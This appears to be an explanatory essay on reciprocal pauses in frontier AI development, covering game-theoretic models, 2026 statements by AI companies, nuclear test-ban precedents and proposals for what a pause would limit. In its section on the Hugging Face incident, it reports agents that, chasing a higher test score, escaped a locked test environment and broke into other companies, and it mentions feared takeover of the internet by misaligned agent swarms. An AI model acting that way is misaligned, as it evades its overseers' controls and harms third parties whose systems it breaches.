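# Reciprocal pauses in frontier AI training and the actors who could undo them

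## What a reciprocal pause is and why rivals do not stop alone

A reciprocal pause is an agreement between rival AI developers, or the states that govern them, to halt or limit the training of their most capable systems, each on condition that the others verifiably do the same. The idea comes from arms control, where a state accepts a limit on its weapons because its rival accepts one too. No developer or state has yet signed such an agreement for AI, though Anthropic and other companies spoke in 2026 of slowing down if their competitors did.

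The agreement would cover frontier training, which means training AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers do this in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and images. In post-training, they train the model further on narrower material, such as worked examples, human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check, so that it follows instructions and carries out long pieces of work. Both phases use compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

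Much of the recent interest in stopping comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. They write that no system can do this yet. They also report that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on.

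### Five kinds of restraint

People use the word "pause" to mean at least five different things. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI hosted by the Center for Effective Altruism. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant.

In a *unilateral halt*, one developer stops regardless of what the others do. This needs no one else's consent and can begin immediately, but Anthropic concedes that it achieves little, since it mostly changes who is in the lead. After developers announced their own temporary pauses in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed verifiable pacing across the frontier, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A *reciprocal halt* binds each party only while the others keep to it, so if one resumes,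 the rest may too.

A *slowdown*, or pacing, lets capabilities keep growing at a lower rate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives each company a development speed between zero (a full stop) and one (a flat-out race). Companies in this model pace when they advance only as fast as safety research does. A *cap* limits the level of capability instead of the rate. Developers may train up to the ceiling as fast as they like but must then stay there.

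A *permanent ban* has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Few prominent proposals go that far. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale technological risks, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but only "until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Sceptics worry that conditions like this would never be met. According to the essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, there is a considerable chance that society will slide into an indefinite de facto ban.

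Halting, slowing and capping describe how much a party gives up, while reciprocity describes when it has to. Two states could agree to a reciprocal cap, slowdown or full stop, and the term "reciprocal pause" covers all three. Even a full stop leaves some danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that already exceed what safety research can handle continue to produce risk during a pause until safety research catches up.

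### The racing argument

Many people who want to press on grant that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Their objection to stopping is about the rival, and it has three premises:

1. If we stop, others will continue.
2. Whoever continues will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Living under that advantage is worse for us than a race in which everyone runs.

Versions of the argument for continuing circulate among both companies and states. In the company version, which Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, each laboratory may believe that it is more careful than its competitors, and each therefore concludes that it should stay in front. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for states in 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring decisive economic and military superiority, and he thought the hope of an international safety treaty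 "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes that remark and disputes it.

The premise about lasting advantage is questionable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build human-level general AI could dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that an early lead becomes decisive only if military capability jumps. If it improves gradually, other states can keep up with their own projects. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect a jump, because a developer whose AI speeds up its research could turn a small lead into a large one.

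Whether falling behind is worse than a shared race depends on how dangerous the race is. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A state that cares above all about its own survival will then build, since 10% is less than 20%, even though it knows it is risking everyone's lives.

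Reciprocity is meant to remove the assumption that others will continue. In the example, leaving aside any benefits of superintelligence, an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision, even if everyone feared Chinese dominance and AI as much as before.

The other two premises still hold under the agreement, however. If continuing alone brings a lasting advantage, every party has a reason to sign and then cheat. Definitions of a reciprocal pause therefore require verification, meaning any process that gives one party evidence that another is keeping to the rules. The essay *We're Not Ready* describes how, under rules that rely largely on honour, the people most worried about the risks could drop out of AI development while those least worried race ahead.

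### Two games

A simple game makes the reasoning exact. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented numbers, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

These payoffs match the premises of the racing argument that pausing alone (0) is worse than a shared race (2) and that racing alone brings an advantage over the rival (3 against 0). Racing alone is still worth less than a mutual pause (4), perhaps because the lone racer runs the risk of disaster. The argument also assumes that others will continue, which here depends on what A expects B to do.

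Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing gives A 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. Racing gives A 3 with probability *p* and 2 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected payoff is 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

That is a high threshold. Suppose A wants a mutual pause more than any other outcome and thinks it 60% likely that B will pause. Pausing is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. B reasons the same way about A and also races. They end with 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 from a mutual pause, and neither is greedy or indifferent to the danger. If A instead thought it 80% likely that B would pause, pausing would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A would pause.

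Game theorists call this an assurance problem, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both sides pausing or both racing, because each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The obstacle to a pause is that each side lacks confidence that the other will stop, and good evidence about what the other is doing can provide that confidence.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pausing is at least as good only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* to be at least 2. No probability exceeds 1, so A always does better by racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Better information alone does not solve it, because even if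 A is certain that B will pause, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing.

Any penalty larger than 1 on the lone racer makes a mutual pause stable, and a penalty of exactly 2 brings back the assurance problem, with its threshold of two thirds. If inspectors catch only half the cheating, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

The penalty can also be the collapse of the pause itself. Suppose the game repeats and each side responds to any cheating by racing in every later round. A cheater gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that, while an honest party gets 4 every round. If a party values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before it, honesty is the better choice when 4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/3. Fairly patient rivals could therefore police each other without an outside authority. But the threat to race later can't deter cheating if a single act of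 cheating would settle the contest for good.

### Which game AI resembles

Much of the disagreement about pausing is about whether racing alone is better or worse than pausing together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, in which each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, that the prize is uncertain, and that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race.

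Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma. Their text gives payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for a race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for its rival. The same arithmetic as before puts the threshold at one in nine, so even quite unreliable verification would be enough. But this result depends on the 10, which reflects their judgement that a race would be ruinous for everyone. A government that does not share that judgement has no reason to accept the threshold.

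Roussel and colleagues try to locate the point at which one game turns into the other. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. The authors measure the harm from that loss, *C*, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little doubt about the technology. Their formulas then give two thresholds:

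- Below a *C* of about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it does not. This is the assurance problem.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Both thresholds fall if winning is worth less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper is a preprint without peer review, the game has a single round, and the 15% comes from surveys of expert opinion. Two of the paper's authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Still, the model shows how the parties' estimate of the danger can change the nature of their rivalry.

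Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division with a different model, in which two profit-seeking companies adjust their speed continuously. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, where both companies move at the speed of safety research, still is. In between, both can be equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Pacing together beats racing together once the danger outweighs the extra growth that racing brings, which the model expresses as λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here λ is the effective risk of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety progress, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow when both race. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a cheater builds a larger lead before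 anyone reacts.

Not all sceptics about a pause have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir considers the conditional slowdown at the frontier the best version of the proposal but still thinks geopolitics will defeat it, because Washington and Beijing do not trust each other and could not confirm compliance. Trust would make no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma, so his objection reads more naturally as an assurance problem in which *p* is far too low. Better verification would therefore answer part of it.

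The two governments may have different payoffs. If one thinks the danger is small, it may value racing alone at 5, while its more frightened rival values it at 3. The first will race whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, does better by racing too, because it gets 2 from racing and 0 from pausing alone. The situation is an assurance problem only if both governments fear the race and each knows that the other does.

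### The open letter of 2023

The best-known call for a pause shows how little a request achieves in either game. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

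Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained its terms in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue. The pause might apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, since most researchers regarded a run's total computation as a good proxy for the resulting model's power. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may prove uncontrollable. It also suspected that the companies would have liked a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on.

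No laboratory paused, an outcome that fits several explanations equally well. Felstead thinks it was plainly because none could be confident that the others would follow, which is the assurance problem and fits the institute's own suspicion about the companies. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also have kept training, as would developers who thought GPT-4's successors safe enough to build. The institute had asked for a verifiable pause without naming an inspector, a test of compliance or a penalty for cheating, so a laboratory inclined to stop had little new reason to think its rivals would.

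## Conditional offers by AI developers

In 2026 the leading developers began to describe when they would slow down. Unlike the 2023 open letter, these statements come from the companies that would have to stop, so a rival could in principle act on them if they are specific enough.

### The parts of a reciprocal offer

A reciprocal offer has the form "we will do this for as long as they do that". It has to name four things:

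1. the act, meaning what the party making the offer will do or stop doing
2. the condition, meaning what others have to do in return
3. the parties whose conduct counts
4. the judge, who decides whether those parties have met the condition

A developer could, for example, promise not to start any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP as long as three named competitors don't either, with an inspector acceptable to all four certifying this every month. The promise binds the developer less if any of these terms is missing. If it is vague about what the developer will not do, the developer can keep its word by postponing something it had little wish to do. If it doesn't name the competitors, the developer can always point to another company that is still training. Without an inspector, each company decides for itself when the promise has lapsed.

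Even a complete offer may not lead to a pause. If two developers each promise to stop training once the other has stopped, both can continue for years without breaking their word, because neither has met the other's condition. The promises are consistent with both stopping and with both continuing, which are also the two stable outcomes of the assurance problem. To move from continuing to stopping, the developers need a common date for stopping or one developer willing to stop first.

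### Anthropic's statement of June

Anthropic made the year's first prominent offer in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that developers had stopped and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

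Anthropic's statement specifies an act and a condition, though loosely. The word "expect" makes it a forecast of the company's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. The parties are the developers "at or near the frontier", a group with no agreed membership. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open. It committed to researching the missing systems and bringing companies and policymakers together to discuss them.

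Anthropic therefore gave up nothing when it made the offer, because nobody could yet meet the condition. It acknowledged the difficulty, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the inspection system behind the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a whole class of missiles, took decades to build. Such an offer can still be useful because it specifies what others would have to build before they could check whether the company keeps its word.

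Some readers suspected other motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. It also described the statement as a call for the world's major laboratories to slow or pause, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote. A reciprocal pause would depend partly on what Chinese developers do, so it matters if they hear an offer described as a commercially motivated demand.

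### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

The subject became urgent in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents, trying to raise their score, escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new capabilities.

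Late that month, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) that it had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. In a passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

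The letter contains no offer. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, and employees could not have bound their employers to one anyway. They diagnosed the assurance problem and requested the judge that the June statement lacked.

In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) made a more demanding request of the companies themselves. It called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The Assembly presented this as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. However, antitrust law might prevent competitors from negotiating such a framework, as Felstead warns.

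### Amodei's three steps and the replies

OpenAI's leaders had by then moved towards a conditional slowdown. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI reported the same day that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Five days later, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff the company was open to slowing down if other leading laboratories did too. The report does not specify a rate, the laboratories involved or a means of checking.

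In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or act independently in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them.

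His plan has three steps, and each depends on other parties to a different degree:

- Each company gives independent assessors, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to these embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support.
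- The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing would not mean halting training. He came close to making a reciprocal offer in the second step, but he did not say what Anthropic would do if, for instance, OpenAI and Google accepted a limit and xAI refused.

Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. That condition is hard to meet because any one company or country could prevent it by refusing to pause.

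So a rival matched only the step that required no partner. The match is imperfect because, according to thezvi, both companies have since given their evaluators less access than an employee has. OpenAI thinks the larger steps should lead to an international organisation. Its *Built for broad benefit* calls for one that could coordinate action among leading AI efforts, including a slowdown when needed. The same document lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

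### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

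None of these acts is a slowdown or depends on what the other signatories do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' commitment to the controls "regardless of whether this is required". The companies made parallel promises, and the text gives them no right to respond if one of them breaks its promise.

The accord became easier to test on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls, Reuters reported. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and each company will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. These steps are modest, but the companies have to take them by the same public dates. A company that misses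 a date will give its rivals a reason to doubt any larger promise it makes later.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. After finishing a powerful new model, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

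A statute would avoid the problem of circular promises described earlier, because it would bind every American developer on the same day and none would have to act first. It would not cover developers in China. The National reported that Amodei proposed restrictions on them, including export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and a block on remote access to data centres.

He also announced two measures that Anthropic would take on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along by then. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would also not use that model for research into making future models more capable.

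Olle Häggström (2026) scorned the shorter, 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now put the reduced speed at 85. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540. The actual delay could be shorter, since developers could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company might lengthen the period over time.

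Amodei was less open to a pause than Anthropic had been in June. He called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that this objection seems to concern a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If the answer is yes, the June offer still stands. But Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if everyone stopped.

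A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and that these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

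The company would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI considers its own progress on perplexity commercially sensitive but published it as a step towards a shared measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

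In the same text, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But it does not say what it would do if they did, or who would enforce the standards.

| Statement | Act | Condition | Parties | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Slow down or pause temporarily | Others verifiably do the same | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Open |
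| Employees' letter, July | None | None | None | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei's second step, September | Limit the rate of unchecked progress | Industry-wide coordination | Frontier companies in democracies | Embedded evaluators, in part |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and audits | None | Six signatories | Each company's auditor and board |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Waiting periods and safety thresholds | None, as the law would bind all | Companies under US law | Government and independent testers |
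| OpenAI, November | Show safeguards at each threshold | Shared standards | Every frontier laboratory | Open |

### Pauses that asked nothing in return

Both companies also paused some work unconditionally while they were discussing conditions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced in August, after the July pause, that it had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times.

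None of these pauses was reciprocal, but they could make a reciprocal pause more likely by changing what rivals expect. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer does best to pause if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. Suppose developer A puts that chance at 60%, then sees developer B voluntarily delay a training run. If B would do this 60% of the time when willing to pause and 30% of the time when unwilling, A should raise its estimate to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, which is high enough for A to pause. But if B would have delayed just as often when unwilling, A's estimate should stay at 60%.

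The reason for a pause affects how much rivals can infer from it. Any company whose agents had just broken into another firm would probably stop to repair its defences, whether or not it wanted a wider slowdown. OpenAI's pauses followed such incidents, so they are weak evidence that it wants one. Anthropic insisted that no incident or suspected incident had prompted its six-week delay, which makes the delay stronger evidence. It would be stronger still if outsiders could tell how much the company gave up by waiting. Anthropic said it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which it may have needed to do anyway.

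### Osgood's theory

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described how a series of one-sided steps could end an arms race. He called the strategy "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction" (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance, explains its purpose and invites the other to respond in whatever way it chooses. It then takes the step on the announced date, even if the rival hasn't responded, and in a form the rival can check. Several more steps follow. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival exploits the situation, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to survive if it has misjudged the rival.

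GRIT differs from an ordinary conditional offer because the first steps are unconditional, and only the size of the later ones depends on what the rival does. This removes the deadlock in which each side waits for the other. The rival may take the concessions and give nothing back, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small. In 1978 the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory experiments on the method and found support for most of its rules, but people playing simple games for small stakes have far less to lose than a government or an AI company.

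The September evaluator commitments came close to Osgood's pattern because Anthropic moved first and said why, and OpenAI followed. OpenAI also took a voluntary first step by publishing its perplexity scores, though its rivals cannot check them. The pauses fit the theory less well. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay after it had begun, and neither company said it would pause for longer if the other paused too. A rival that wanted to respond would not have known what it would get in return.

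### The test moratorium and the initiatives of 1991

In nuclear history, one series of reciprocal steps formed slowly and then broke down, while another formed within days. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. In August President Eisenhower had offered to stop US tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, if the Soviet Union also refrained.

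The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the three powers conducted no nuclear explosions for almost three years, even though they had no treaty. The moratorium might have ended in its first week if Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly.

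The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, which it did two days later. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared while the moratorium was still in force. It also cited French nuclear tests, which had begun in 1960 and were not covered by the moratorium, as a reason to resume. An informal pause in AI could likewise break if a capable developer stayed outside it.

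The reciprocal steps of 1991 came much faster. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited Moscow to respond but did not wait for a reply. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty or inspections.

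Circumstances made the reciprocal cuts easier. The Soviet Union was falling apart, both governments worried about who would control its weapons, and the US armed forces had less and less use for the ones they gave up. Bush could therefore take the first step without relying on Gorbachev to respond. But without inspections, the cuts were hard to verify. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, and the United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping its commitments.

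Both cases suggest beginning with steps that carry a tolerable risk for the first mover and that the rival can see. Atmospheric nuclear tests were hard to hide, and bombers coming off alert were visible from outside. Outsiders cannot tell that a training run has been postponed unless somebody inside the company confirms it. Evaluator access is therefore a sensible first step in AI, because it would make later steps visible.

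### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Osgood's method also requires the side that goes first to carry out what it has announced, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was meant to push staff to build the safeguards in time, since the company would otherwise have to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

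The change can be read as a move towards reciprocity. Anthropic's old pledge applied regardless of what other developers did, and the company concluded that stopping alone could leave the field to less careful companies. Four months later, it said it expected to stop if the others did.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was the industry's best-known promise of unilateral restraint, and the company rewrote it when keeping it became a competitive disadvantage, without needing anyone else's consent. Rivals have to consider that when deciding how much to rely on Anthropic's next announcement. The November delay is a reason to trust the company more, since it gave up at least six weeks when no competitor was bound to do the same. The pause ends in January 2027 unless Anthropic decides that its safety work is unfinished, and it has not said that a matching delay by OpenAI or Google would make any difference.

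## What a pause would forbid, what would trigger it and what would end it

Anthropic acknowledged in June that a credible pause needs a trigger and a condition for lifting it, but specified neither. Researchers outside the companies have tried to specify both, in one case with a complete draft treaty. They disagree about when a pause should begin, partly because they disagree about what it should limit.

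### Four things a pause could limit

Most proposals limit training compute, which roughly indicates a model's capability and which developers can estimate before a run begins. Frontier runs also need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which outsiders can track more easily than ideas. But proposals differ on where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

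A compute limit does not cover improvements made without a large new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for making them. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question. The last technique takes place during inference, when a finished model is run, and needs no further training. None of the existing legal thresholds the paper surveys imposes any duty on inference.

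*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit measured capability, because that would apply to what people fear, however the developer achieved it. They settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a test shows that a model is over a capability limit, the model exists and somebody could steal it.

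The tests are also unreliable. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. He would like tests that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build one with a model's help.

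Post-training needs a separate limit because many capable models already exist, and anyone can download some of them and train them further. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted accordingly. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes recent research finding that more compute systematically improves the results, as it does in pretraining. The compute is harder to measure because developers can use it for a larger model, more attempts, learning from those attempts or better scoring. A rule that counted only the learning would leave the compute for attempts and scoring unlimited.

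Automated AI research is the activity most directly connected to recursive self-improvement, and the hardest to limit. It consists largely of running finished models, so a cap on training does not restrict it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, given how much work OpenAI reported its agents were doing by September 2026. Scher and colleagues did foresee that controls would have to cover inference too once AI could automate much of AI development. Authorities would then have to detect forbidden work on the chips or, as *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests, verify that the chips run only approved models.

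Automated research has no accepted unit of measurement either. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids the problem by keeping a new model away from such work for a fixed number of days. Broader bans need to define the research they cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations, but leaves that definition open.

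### A pause triggered by a failed test

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's bad test result would stop its rivals as well. It has five steps:

1. *Test.* Developers or outside evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people or finding security flaws. A model fails if it has them to a sufficient degree.
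2. *Pause.* The developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. *Notify.* The other developers learn of the result, either directly or through a third party, and pause the same activities.
4. *Investigate.* The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
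5. *Resume.* Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which give progressively more power to outsiders.
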